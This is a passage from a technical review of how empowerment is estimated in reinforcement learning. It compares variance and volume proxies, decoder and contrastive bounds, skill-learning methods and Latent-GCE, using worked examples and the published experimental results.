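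In a maze with a short narrow path and a longer wide one, the agent with the volume term took the wide path, while an agent with only the navigation reward took the narrow one and collided more often. The drone experiment used 100 maps with obstacles of random width and position:

| Agent | Success rate | Time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation reward only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
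| c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

With c = 1, the drone spent 73% less time within 10 cm of an obstacle. On 100 maps, a gain of 7 percentage points could be chance, but a gain of 17 is unlikely to be. Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they ran no significance tests, ablations or comparisons with other safety methods. The results support using reachable volume as a safety signal, though a simple penalty for flying close to walls might have worked as well. The experiments did not test how well reachable volume estimates capacity.

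### Variance of final states

An even cheaper proxy is the variance of the final states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used it to train assistants for people whose goals the assistant does not know. The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c_emp × (the person's empowerment),

so it learns to widen the person's options instead of guessing a goal. Because the assistant had to learn while a person was playing, Du and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy. They adapted the sparse sampling that Salge and colleagues had used in a world of blocks, but computed the variance of the end states instead of counting them. They state that this assumes strong signals and noise that is the same everywhere.

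Variance ranks states correctly in a linear system with a single output, because variance and capacity both rise with the gain. With two outputs, the ranking can be wrong. For example, one state might have singular values 3 and 0.5, and another 2 and 2. Equally strong random actions then give total variances in the ratio 9.25 to 8 at any power P, but the first state has the higher capacity only when P is below 1.25.

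In nonlinear systems the error can be much larger. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. In one state, the agent can bring about only the outcomes +10 and −10. If both are equally likely, the variance is 100, but the capacity is 1 bit. In another state, the agent can reach any point between −1 and 1. A uniform distribution over these points has a variance of only 1/3, but the small-noise formula gives log₂(2/0.0413), about 5.6 bits. *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels* (Thangaraj, Kramer and Böcherer, 2015) rederives an upper bound that equals 5.63 bits here, so the true value lies within 0.03 bits of the formula. Capacity depends on how many outcomes the agent can tell apart, so it is higher in the second state even though the outcomes there are closer together and their variance is lower.

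For a pendulum, Du and colleagues compared the variance landscape with a known empowerment landscape by eye. Both had their maximum at the upright position and low values where the pendulum had too little energy to reach the top. A more informative test used a grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. There they could also estimate empowerment directly, by counting the distinct end states of 1,000 random trajectories:

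| Assistant's objective | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Counted empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Variance | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Inferring one of two known goals | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Inferring the goal when it is not on the list | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |

The percentages show how often the person reached the goal, and the step counts are averages over successful trials. The variance proxy preserved the success rate, but the person needed 68% more steps in the corner and 40% more in the centre than with counted empowerment. So the proxy noticeably changed the assistant's behaviour even in a small world. Du and colleagues attribute the 1% of trials that failed to the inaccurate measure, which sometimes led the assistant to block the goal.

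They then tested variance in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot that could not see the site adjusted the player's commands. Its bonus was the variance of the lander's final position over 10 random trajectories. With simulated players who took a wrong action 30% of the time, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. With players who tended to repeat their last action, it made almost no difference (38.4% without and 37.3% with it). Twenty human players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They felt more in control on average, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

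The improvement for human players is large, but it is not evidence that variance tracks empowerment in this game. Nobody trained a copilot on a more accurate estimate for comparison, and a variance computed from 10 Gaussian samples has a standard error of 47%. The bonus made the lander slower and more stable, which a direct penalty on speed might also have done. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The reward also accounts only for the person being helped. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant trained to help one person can leave a bystander with less influence over what happens.

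### Randomness the agent does not control

The entropy of the outcome, used as a proxy for empowerment, includes the randomness h(S′|A), which mutual information subtracts. For example, an agent in a calm place might be able to move to any point on a 1-metre stretch, with noise of 0.01 metres. In a gale, it has no control, and the wind drops it anywhere on a 10-metre stretch.

| Place | Entropy of the outcome | Variance | Capacity |
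|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 bits | 0.083 | 4.6 bits |
| Gale | 3.32 bits | 8.3 | 0 bits |

Entropy and variance both prefer the gale. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

Repeating each action sequence several times separates the two sources of spread. The total variance is the variance of the sequences' mean outcomes plus the average variance within a sequence, and only the first term reflects the agent's influence. Dividing the first term by the second gives a signal-to-noise ratio. Using this ratio removes the bias toward the gale but does not correct the error in the example with +10 and −10.

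For volume, the remedy is to measure each small piece of the reachable set in units of the local noise. If σ(x) is the noise at outcome x, the small-noise capacity becomes

C ≈ log₂ ∫ dx / (4.13σ(x))^d.

If the noise is 0.01 on one half of a 1-metre stretch and 0.1 on the other, the integral is 12.1 + 1.2 = 13.3 cells, or 3.7 bits. Abbott and Machta measure length this way, using the Fisher information, and find that at low noise the mutual information grows as the logarithm of that length.

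### Units and coordinates

Measuring in centimetres instead of metres adds log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, to the entropy of each coordinate. If all states have the same dimension, their entropies rise by the same amount and their order stays the same. The change of unit can still affect behaviour, because in the reward log(cλ), switching a three-dimensional volume from cubic metres to cubic centimetres has the same effect as multiplying the safety coefficient by a million.

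Total variance is more sensitive to the choice of units, because it adds quantities measured in different units. Suppose state s has a variance of 1 m² in position and 0.1 m²/s² in speed, and state t has variances of 0.1 and 2 in the same units. The totals are 1.1 and 2.1, so t ranks first. If position is measured in centimetres and speed still in metres per second, the totals become 10,000.1 and 1,002, and s ranks first.

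A nonlinear change of coordinates can also reverse the ranking of states by volume. Suppose one state can reach distances from 1 to 2 metres and another can reach distances from 10 to 12 metres. The second interval is longer in metres, but on a natural logarithmic scale the first has length 0.69 and the second 0.18.

Mutual information does not change under any such reversible transformation, as long as the noise is transformed too. With constant noise of 0.01 metres, the two states have 4.6 and 5.6 bits of empowerment. On the logarithmic scale, the noise at distance x is about 0.01/x, which is much smaller for the distant state, so the integral above gives the same capacities. If the sensor instead has a constant relative error, its noise is constant on the logarithmic scale, and the nearer state does have more empowerment.

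Treating the noise as equal in a chosen set of coordinates is therefore an assumption about the sensor, even when a neural network learns the coordinates. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, recommend that researchers report the resolution or noise model and hold it fixed when comparing the empowerment of different systems.

### Objectives that reward entropy itself

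Some researchers maximise entropy as a goal in its own right. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible. Their agent maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ)],

where α is positive and β is zero or positive. The second entropy is the uncontrolled randomness that empowerment subtracts. Here it either has no weight or counts in the agent's favour.

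In one grid-world experiment, actions in one room led to random neighbouring cells. An agent with a positive β could be drawn into that room, though a sufficiently far-sighted one avoided it because it could not reliably reach food there. In another world, an agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1, because the pet's wandering then counted as entropy.

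Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their agent with an empowerment-maximising agent. On a cart with a hinged pole, the empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, while theirs swung it from side to side. They regard the empowerment agent's behaviour as too predictable, which is an objection to empowerment as a goal rather than to the accuracy with which it is computed.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* notes that a negative β makes the occupancy objective approximate empowerment, because the agent then seeks varied actions with predictable results. The approximation can still be poor. If a pinned robot has five available commands, none of which moves it, its action entropy can be log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits while its empowerment is zero. This problem is less visible in the grid worlds of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, because agents next to a wall have fewer actions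 available.

Causal entropic forcing rewards the entropy of future paths. It differs from empowerment even in a deterministic world, because it counts two routes to the same place as different futures. On the open grid from the first section, five steps allow 3,125 paths, or 11.6 bits, but these paths end in only 61 cells, so empowerment is 5.93 bits.

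## Lower bounds learned from samples

In the gale example, an observer can't tell from the agent's final position which action it took, but in the calm place the observer can work out roughly what it did. Mutual information is symmetric, so a neural network can estimate it by learning to guess the action from the start and end states. This network, called a decoder, needs only samples of what happened, not the equations of motion, and it gives a lower bound on the capacity. The gap between the bound and the capacity varies between states, sometimes by enough to reverse their ranking by empowerment.

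### The decoder bound

Written from the side of the action, the mutual information is

I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s) = E[log₂ p(a|s′,s) − log₂ p(a|s)],

where E is the average over actions drawn from the source distribution and the outcomes they produce. The researcher chooses the source p(a|s) and therefore knows it. The posterior p(a|s′,s), which gives the probability of each action once the outcome is known, is usually out of reach. Putting a learned decoder q(a|s′,s) in its place gives

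B(s) = E[log₂ q(a|s′,s) − log₂ p(a|s)].

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

I − B = E[log₂ p(a|s′,s) − log₂ q(a|s′,s)].

The gap between I(A;S′|s) and B(s) is the divergence between the true posterior and the decoder, averaged over outcomes. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two agree, so B(s) ≤ I(A;S′|s) ≤ C(s). David Barber and Felix Agakov published the bound in 2003. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives it step by step and notes the practical advantage that training requires only real transitions. For a fixed source, the best decoder is the one that assigns the highest average log-probability to the actions the agent took, so training it is ordinary supervised learning.

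### Three gaps

The shortfall C(s) − B(s) is the sum of three gaps, none of which can be negative:

- The source gap is the capacity minus the information that the current source transmits.
- The decoder gap is the divergence that remains with the best decoder of the chosen type, such as the best Gaussian.
- The training gap is what the current decoder loses compared with that best one.

Like any proxy, the bound ranks two states correctly if their total gaps differ by less than their capacities do. The gaps can differ a lot, because a single network usually serves all states and is most accurate where it has the most training data. Rarely visited states then look less empowered than they are. If the agent avoids them for that reason, the data stay scarce and the error persists.

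### A folded action

The decoder gap alone can reverse the order of two states, even after perfect training. Suppose an agent can set a lever to any position a between −1 and 1. In state s, the sensor reading s′ is the lever's distance from the centre, |a|, plus uniform noise of width 0.02. In state t, the reading is the position a plus uniform noise of width 1. The agent can choose 51 positions with non-overlapping readings in state s and three in state t, so the capacities are log₂ 51 and log₂ 3.

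| Quantity | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5.67 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Information, actions uniform on −1 to 1 | 5.66 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Bound with the best Gaussian decoder | 0.38 bits | 1.11 bits |
| The same bound, actions uniform on 0 to 1 | 5.40 bits | 0.47 bits |

If the sensor reads 0.6 in state s, the lever is close to either 0.6 or −0.6. A Gaussian has only one peak, so the best fit is centred on 0, where the lever cannot be, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. In state t, the possible actions form a single interval, and a Gaussian that approximates a uniform distribution loses only ½ log₂(2πe/12), or 0.25 bits. The total gap between the bound and the capacity is 5.29 bits in s and 0.48 in t, a difference of 4.81 bits. The capacity of s is only 4.09 bits higher than that of t, so the bound ranks t above s.

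Restricting the source in s to positive actions fixes the problem. The agent can still reach every outcome, because negative actions lead to the same outcomes as positive ones, and the decoder has only one interval to find. A method that optimises source and decoder together can therefore succeed where one with a fixed source fails. A decoder made of two Gaussians would also work.

Joint optimisation may still not find the repair, because an optimiser that follows the slope of the bound has almost no slope to follow from a balanced start. Moving the source from 50% positive actions to 60% changes the bound by less than 0.001 bits. The gain reaches about 0.2 bits at 90% and about 1.4 bits at 99%.

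### Learning from interaction

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the 2015 paper by Mohamed and Rezende, turned the decoder bound into an algorithm for agents that see only images. The agent draws an action sequence from the source, carries it out, and records the start and end states. The decoder then learns to assign a higher probability to the sequence. For a fixed decoder, the best source has the form

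p(a|s) = exp(β E[ln q(a|s′,s)]) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β controls how widely the source may spread. The estimate of empowerment, in nats, is ln Z(s)/β. (One nat is 1.44 bits.)

If the decoder equals the true posterior and β = 1, alternating between these two updates is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, as the paper shows in an appendix. The learned version replaces the posterior with a network and uses another network to avoid computing Z(s), which would require a sum over all action sequences. Mohamed and Rezende trained a normalised source h(a|s) and a function ψ(s) together to minimise the squared error between ln h(a|s) + ψ(s) and β ln q(a|s′,s). If the fit is exact, ψ(s) equals ln Z(s), and estimating empowerment takes a single evaluation of ψ.

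The parameter β comes from a limit on the source's entropy, which keeps a continuous source from spreading without bound. It also changes the objective, which with an exact decoder is the mutual information plus (1/β − 1) times the entropy of the source. If β is below 1, having several routes to the same place raises a state's value, although it does not raise the capacity.

The decoder predicts an action sequence one action at a time, using only the start state, the end state and the preceding action, which is too little memory for some problems. Suppose an agent takes three steps along a line, each to the left or right. It can end in four places, so the capacity is 2 bits. If it chooses each step at random, the information is 1.81 bits, but the best bound this decoder can give is 1.31 bits. An agent that ends one step to the right must have stepped left exactly once, and a decoder that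 uses only the preceding action can't always determine whether that step has already happened. A better source again removes this shortfall. If the agent uses just one sequence for each destination, the decoder can identify the sequence with certainty, and the bound reaches 2 bits.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with Blahut-Arimoto in three room layouts with at most 400 states, a horizon of five steps and images of 20 by 20 pixels. In each layout, both methods placed the maximum at the same location, such as the centre of a cross-shaped room. For the layout with two rooms they also plotted the values against each other. The fitted line had a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.083 nats, or −0.12 bits, and R² was 0.90. (The text gives the correlation as 1.00, but an R² of 0.90 implies 0.95, so the 1.00 is presumably the slope.)

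The estimates agree well with the true values but can still misrank some states. The scatter around the line is about a third as large as the spread of the true values. If both are roughly normal, the estimates put about one pair of states in ten in the wrong order. Most of these will be pairs with similar empowerment, which are the pairs an agent compares when it chooses its next step.

The paper shows sensible behaviour in larger worlds. Empowerment was high around boxes the agent could push and low around fixed ones, and an agent threatened by lava walled it off. The only continuous test was a physics simulation in which the agent, whose actions were two-dimensional forces, learned to stay away from a predator that chased it. The true capacity there was unknown, so the test provides no evidence that the empowerment values were accurate. Zhao and colleagues later compared learned bounds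 directly on continuous systems.

### Differentiating through a model

If the dynamics are known or learned as a smooth function, an optimiser can compute how a small change in the source would change the outcome and the decoder's guess. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, used such a model without a decoder. They described the outcome of each action by a Gaussian and approximated the average outcome distribution by a second Gaussian, g, obtained by passing the mean and variance of the actions through the model. The divergence between two Gaussians has a formula, so they did not need to sample.

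This estimate is not a lower bound. Replacing the true average distribution with g adds the divergence between the two, as in the upper bound that accompanies Blahut-Arimoto, so for a given source the result is too high unless the overall distribution of outcomes is Gaussian. In the earlier example, where the agent can produce only the outcomes +10 and −10, the method gives 9.97 bits instead of 1 if g has the right mean and variance. The published test was a single landscape for a pendulum, with its maximum at the upright rest position.

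Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, returned to the decoder bound. They used a Gaussian source and a Gaussian decoder, with means and variances computed by neural networks, and trained both on the same objective by differentiating through the dynamics. They argue that this balances the source and decoder better than the earlier method. Without a model of the dynamics, improving the bound with respect to the source amounts to increasing the source's entropy, which is why Mohamed and Rezende needed to limit it. A model allows the objective to also penalize a wider source as soon as its actions become harder to decode.

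A separate control policy, trained on the sum of one-step empowerment over the states it visited, swung a pendulum up and balanced it, kept a ball away from the walls of a box, and held a two-legged robot upright. The ball's estimated empowerment was constant wherever no wall was within reach, as it should be. For the ball and the robot, the method also learned the dynamics from recorded data.

The pendulum result is harder to interpret. By the equations in the paper's appendix, a torque u adds 3uΔt to the next speed and 3uΔt² to the next angle in every state, unless the speed hits a cap of 8 radians per second. With any fixed noise, the one-step capacity is therefore the same at the top and at the bottom, and without noise it is infinite at both. An agent at rest in either position never comes near the cap, so its total capacity over time would be the same in both. If the program followed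 these equations, the agent preferred the upright position because the gap between the bound and the capacity varied, not because the capacity did. The paper also shows a five-step landscape with its peak at the top. Over five steps the capacity does depend on the state, so this peak could reflect the true capacity.

Adding up one-step values can also miss control that takes several actions. Belikov gives an example in which an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. The sensor reads 0 at first, and after the second choice it reads 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. When the choices are random, neither one alone gives any information about the reading that follows it, so both one-step terms are zero. Together, the two choices determine the final reading, so they carry 1 bit of information about it.

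### Skills in place of actions

Long action sequences are hard to decode, so several methods decode a label instead. The agent draws a label z, called a skill, and follows a policy π(a|s,z) that depends on it. The methods differ in what the label should be recognisable from:

| Method | Information it maximises | What a network learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Variational intrinsic control | between the skill and the final state, given the start | the skill, from the start and final states |
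| DIAYN (*Diversity Is All You Need*) | between the skill and the states along the way, plus a bonus for random actions | the skill, from a single state |
| DADS (*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*) | between the skill and the next state, given the current one | the next state, from the current state and the skill |

None of these objectives gives the capacity at each state an agent visits. Ji and colleagues note that skill-learning methods generally assume a fixed start state, so the skills are specific to that state. They also note that these methods maximise effective empowerment, the information that one particular set of skills transmits. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues knew of no method that maximised potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous systems.

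The difference matters most if someone reads a skill-learning reward as an empowerment landscape. Suppose four corridors meet at a junction where every episode starts, and each of four skills leads down one corridor. DIAYN's reward for a state, apart from the bonus, is log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z). At the end of a corridor, the state identifies the skill, so the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This reward measures how well the agent has used the options it had at the start. At the junction, the state doesn't distinguish the skills, so the reward is zero. Over a suitable horizon, however, empowerment is higher at the junction, which gives access to all four corridors, than in the dead ends, which give access to very little.

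DADS conditions on the current state, which brings its objective closer to empowerment, but it averages over the states its skills visit. This average can rise when the skills move to states where they are easier to tell apart, even if no state's capacity changes. In all of these methods, K equally likely skills can carry at most log₂ K bits.

### Picking the right candidate

Contrastive estimators replace guessing by recognition. A network called a critic receives an outcome and K candidate actions, one of which produced the outcome, while the others are random draws from the source. The critic learns a score f(a,s′) that should be highest for the real one. The most common version, InfoNCE, estimates the mutual information as

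log₂ K + E log₂ [exp f(a₁,s′) / Σ exp f(aⱼ,s′)],

where a₁ is the real action and the sum runs over all K candidates. Averaged over fresh samples, this is a lower bound. The fraction is never larger than 1, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K, however good the critic. The reason is the same as in a multiple-choice test: picking the right answer out of eight shows at most 3 bits of knowledge.

This ceiling resembles the one that a finite set of actions imposes, but here it applies even when the agent can choose from a continuous range. To see its effect, suppose each of N equally likely actions leads to its own outcome. With eight candidates and a perfect critic, the estimates are:

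| Distinguishable outcomes | True information | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.90 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 2.99 bits |

The order is right, but the 4-bit difference between the last two states has shrunk to 0.10 bits, and any unevenness in the critic's training can hide a difference that small. The ceiling therefore has little effect on comparisons between states with low empowerment, but it makes the best states nearly tied, and an agent looking for the most empowered state needs to tell those apart. Raising the ceiling by one bit requires twice as many candidates.

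*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) measured the effect on pairs of correlated 20-dimensional Gaussians, whose true mutual information is known. Once the information exceeded the ceiling, InfoNCE's error grew with it, while its variance stayed low. NWJ, an estimator without the ceiling, was correct on average but varied strongly from batch to batch when the information was large.

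Another estimator without a ceiling uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound,

I ≥ E[T(a,s′)] − ln E[exp T(ã,s′)],

in nats, where T is a learned function, a is the action that produced s′, and ã is an independent draw from the source. Rare, very large values of T can dominate the second average, and a finite sample may contain none of them. The estimate is then too high. A flexible network can also make T large on the real pairs in its training data and small on the mismatched ones, which pushes the training estimate up without limit. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE and shows that, as the number of candidates grows, the new version moves smoothly between the Donsker-Varadhan and NWJ bounds, of which Donsker-Varadhan is the tighter.

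### How much a sample can prove

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that this difficulty applies to every estimator that gives a high-confidence lower bound without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a rule turns N samples, with N at least 50, into a number that, for every distribution, is below the true mutual information with 99% probability. Then, for every distribution, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. With 1,000 samples, this limit is about 27 bits, even if the true value is in the hundreds.

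The proof of a related result shows why. The divergence between two distributions p and q can be huge, but if a fraction 1/N of p is mixed into q, the divergence between p and the mixture is at most ln N. With a probability of at least a quarter, N samples from the mixture include none from the added part, so they look exactly like samples from q. A rule that must not overestimate the divergence for the mixture therefore can't return more than ln N for q either. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the mutual information.

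The theorem limits only guaranteed bounds, so an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. The theorem also assumes that the bound is computed from the samples alone. In empowerment, the researcher usually knows the source distribution as well, which allows a much larger guaranteed bound. Suppose an agent makes 100 binary choices at random, and a decoder trained on other data recovers the entire sequence from the outcome in all of 1,000 trials. With 99% confidence, the decoder's error rate is below 0.46%. Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty for a given error rate, then gives a mutual information of at least 99.5 bits.

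Most empowerment values in continuous spaces are below 27 bits, so the ceiling is rarely the main obstacle. The samples must also come from the state being evaluated, and a robot moving through a continuous space almost never returns to exactly the same state, so N is often 1. Estimators therefore rely on the assumption that neighbouring states behave alike. No distribution-free guarantee covers this assumption, and it is least likely to hold near walls and contacts.

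### Effective empowerment

The lack of repeated visits creates a further problem for contrastive methods. The decoys should come from the same start state, but in practice researchers often shuffle the batch, so that they come from other states. Belikov shows that the estimate then approaches a different quantity:

I(S,A;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S).

The extra term measures how well the start state alone predicts the end state. If 100 robots are in separate rooms and cannot move, the term is 6.64 bits, although each robot has zero empowerment.

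*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Myers and colleagues, solves this by training two critics. One scores a future state against the current state and the human's action, and the other scores it against the current state alone. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the overall probability of the future state, leaving log p(s′|s,a) − log p(s′|s) plus a constant. The average of this log ratio is the required information. The constant is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect their order. This depends on the training loss, which requires the critic to pick both the right future for a given state and the right state for a given future. With only the first requirement, any amount could be added to all the scores for a particular state without changing the loss, and the order of the states would be arbitrary.

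Myers and colleagues estimate the effective empowerment of a person whom an AI assistant is helping. The channel's input is the person's current action, drawn from their actual policy, and its output is the state after a random delay, with short delays more likely than long ones. The assistant maximises the discounted sum over time of the mutual information between the two. Myers and colleagues chose this quantity because they had samples only of what people do, not of everything they could do. They also argue that a helper should widen the choices a person makes use of.

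The paper describes the mutual information geometrically, as the distance from the average future distribution to the furthest distribution that an action can produce. This is true only if the person's policy achieves the channel capacity. In the three-state world used earlier to illustrate Blahut-Arimoto, choosing each action with equal probability gives 0.95 bits of mutual information, while the largest divergence is 1.43 bits. The geometric description therefore fits potential empowerment, which the method does not estimate.

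In a grid world with two blocks, the assistant did about as well as the variance proxy of Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, and the variance proxy fell below an assistant that acted at random. The researchers also tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human partner:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
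|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The numbers are the rewards that the pair earned. Myers and colleagues take the grid-world results as evidence that their representations estimate empowerment effectively. The rewards show that the objective is useful for assistance, but an inaccurate estimate could also have earned them. Nobody compared the estimates with exact values, which would have been possible in the smaller grids.

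### Estimates from recorded data

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, try to estimate potential empowerment from recorded data alone. They train 50 skills and, for each, a model that predicts the states it would visit. The model learns from single recorded transitions by treating a state's future as the state itself plus the discounted future of its successor. They then adjust the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart. The estimate is the mutual information between the skill and the predicted future, which cannot exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.

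The model represents each skill's future as a Gaussian of fixed width in a learned space. The estimate is therefore the model's mutual information, which can be higher or lower than the real system's. The method adds noise to the actions so that the information reflects how far apart the skills' futures are, but the average estimate barely changed across noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.1. If this noise set the resolution, a thousandfold increase should have lowered any estimate that was not already at its maximum. This suggests that the model's own precision strongly influences the estimate.

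The empowerment maps were judged by eye because the true values are intractable. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, estimated empowerment peaked at the junctions and fell off in dead ends. When the robot had a ball, it peaked around the ball. In a maze with teleporters that lead to random places, it dropped at their entrances. These patterns are expected, but they don't show how well the method ranks less obvious states.

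Garg and colleagues also adapted four earlier estimators to recorded data:

| Estimator | Input | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Two contrastive critics | single action | noisy, coarse trends only |
| InfoNCE with decoys from a learned policy | single action | failed |
| Donsker-Varadhan | single action | virtually unbounded values |
| DADS-style | skill | at its ceiling of log K almost everywhere |

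Two of these failures match the theory closely. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate has no ceiling and varies widely, and the DADS-style map is an extreme case of states tying at log K. The InfoNCE version used seven decoys, so its estimate could not exceed 3 bits, though errors in its learned models may have mattered more. The comparison isn't quite fair to the first three methods, because they measure the information in a single action under the policy that produced the data. Their maps should differ from a map of skills even if every estimate were exact.

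The new method is also sensitive to one setting, the weight of a penalty that keeps the skills close to the recorded actions. If the weight is too low, the skills rely on predictions that the data don't support, and if it is too high, they can't depart from the recorded behavior. In one dataset, most recordings near the ball showed the robot dribbling. With a weight of 0.001, the map showed the highest empowerment at the ball. With a weight of 0.01, every skill dribbled, so the skill could not be inferred from the outcome, and the map showed a dip in empowerment there. The robot, the ball and the data were the same in both cases, so the reversal came entirely from the source gap.

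## Learning a representation in which the channel is linear

A decoder method has to find a good source and a good decoder for every state. This search would be unnecessary if outcomes depended linearly on the actions, because water-filling would give the capacity directly from the gain matrix. Zhao and colleagues used this idea in Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment (Latent-GCE). Neural networks map observations and action sequences to latent coordinates in which the relation between the two is close to linear. The method needs no equations of motion and works with camera images. Its main weakness is that it assumes a fixed amount of noise in the latent coordinates, although training does not determine their scale.

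### How Latent-GCE works

The method repeats five steps:

1. The control policy acts in the environment. The program records each observation s, the sequence a of the next H actions, and the observation s′ that follows them.
2. An encoder f turns each observation into a vector z = f(s), and an encoder g turns each action sequence into a vector b = g(a). Each encoder has a decoder that tries to reverse it.
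3. Another network takes z and returns a gain matrix G(z), which predicts the later latent state as z′ ≈ G(z)b.
4. The program computes the singular values of G(z) and applies water-filling. The result is the proxy Ĉ(s).
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the control policy, with the proxy as its only reward.

The networks in steps 2 and 3 learn by minimising the average of

|f⁻¹(f(s)) − s|² + |g⁻¹(g(a)) − a|² + |G(f(s))g(a) − f(s′)|²,

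where f⁻¹ and g⁻¹ are the decoders. The first two terms measure the reconstruction error and keep the encoders from discarding information. The third measures the prediction error and makes the later latent state linear in the latent actions. It can still depend on the starting state in any way.

In the classic control experiments, where the agent observes the state directly, the encoders return their input unchanged. These experiments test how well a network can learn a gain matrix. Only the experiments with the image-based pendulum and a hopping robot test whether a network can learn suitable coordinates.

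Like Salge and colleagues' least-squares fit, the prediction equation has no constant term for the passive outcome K(s). Suppose there is a single action with mean m and variance v in the data. If the true relation is s′ = K + ga, the best fit without a constant has the gain

g + Km / (m² + v).

For a hanging pendulum, K is 3.14 radians. If the policy's actions there average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted gain is too high by 1.2. The estimate can therefore depend on the policy that collects the data.

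Learned encoders can avoid this error by making one latent action coordinate constant, but water-filling then treats the constant as something the agent controls. With K = 3.14, a true gain of 0.1 and P = 1, the computed capacity is 1.72 bits instead of 0.007. The published landscapes look sensible, so the program may have handled the constant in a way the paper does not describe.

### The experiments

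Zhao and colleagues first tested Latent-GCE against four other learned methods on a ball in a two-dimensional box and on a pendulum. Two of the other methods use decoder bounds, and the remaining two are the skill-learning methods DIAYN and DADS. The researchers compared the landscapes of all five methods, but trained control policies only with Latent-GCE and the two decoder methods.

| Method | Ball landscape | Pendulum landscape | Ball policy | Pendulum policy |
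|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-GCE | high in the centre | resembles the reference | stable | consistently stable |
| Karl and colleagues | high in the centre | resembles the reference | stable | not consistent |
| Mohamed and Rezende | high in the centre | does not | stable | not consistent |
| DIAYN | high in the centre | does not | – | – |
| DADS | high in the centre | does not | – | – |

All five methods passed the ball test, so it does not distinguish between them. On the pendulum, Karl and colleagues' method also produced a landscape that resembled the reference, but the policy trained with it did not reliably balance the pole. They had balanced a pendulum with their own version, so differences in settings may explain part of the failure. Latent-GCE's landscape settled within about 200,000 interaction steps, and its policy within about a million.

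When each method was trained with 10 random seeds, Latent-GCE had the smallest spread in average empowerment relative to its mean, and it settled fastest. This stability is useful in a reward, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, since a method that always returned the same wrong number would have no spread. Relative spread also depends on each method's offset. Values of 10 ± 0.5 bits have a relative spread of 5%, while values of 1 ± 0.5 bits have a relative spread of 50%, although both vary by 0.5 bits.

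Zhao and colleagues compared the empowerment reward with two task-specific rewards on a cart with a hinged pole. One penalised the pole's squared angle from the vertical at every step, and the other was given only when the pole was within 18 degrees of vertical. Training with the empowerment reward led to a similar final performance and was about as fast as training with the squared-angle penalty.

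For the image-based pendulum, the input was two consecutive 64 by 64 pixel images, since a single image doesn't show the speed. Starting from the upright position, the model predicted the latent state after three different torque sequences, and the decoded predictions matched images of the real outcomes. The empowerment landscape resembled the reference, and the trained policy swung the pendulum up and balanced it. Mohamed and Rezende's method did not assign high empowerment to the upright position.

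The hardest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a horizon of 64 steps. The trained policy kept the torso at a height of about 1 throughout a 200-step evaluation episode, whereas a random policy fell over. The researchers did not test any other estimator on this robot. With Chung and colleagues' later method, the robot settled into a crouch instead. The trained policy used a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

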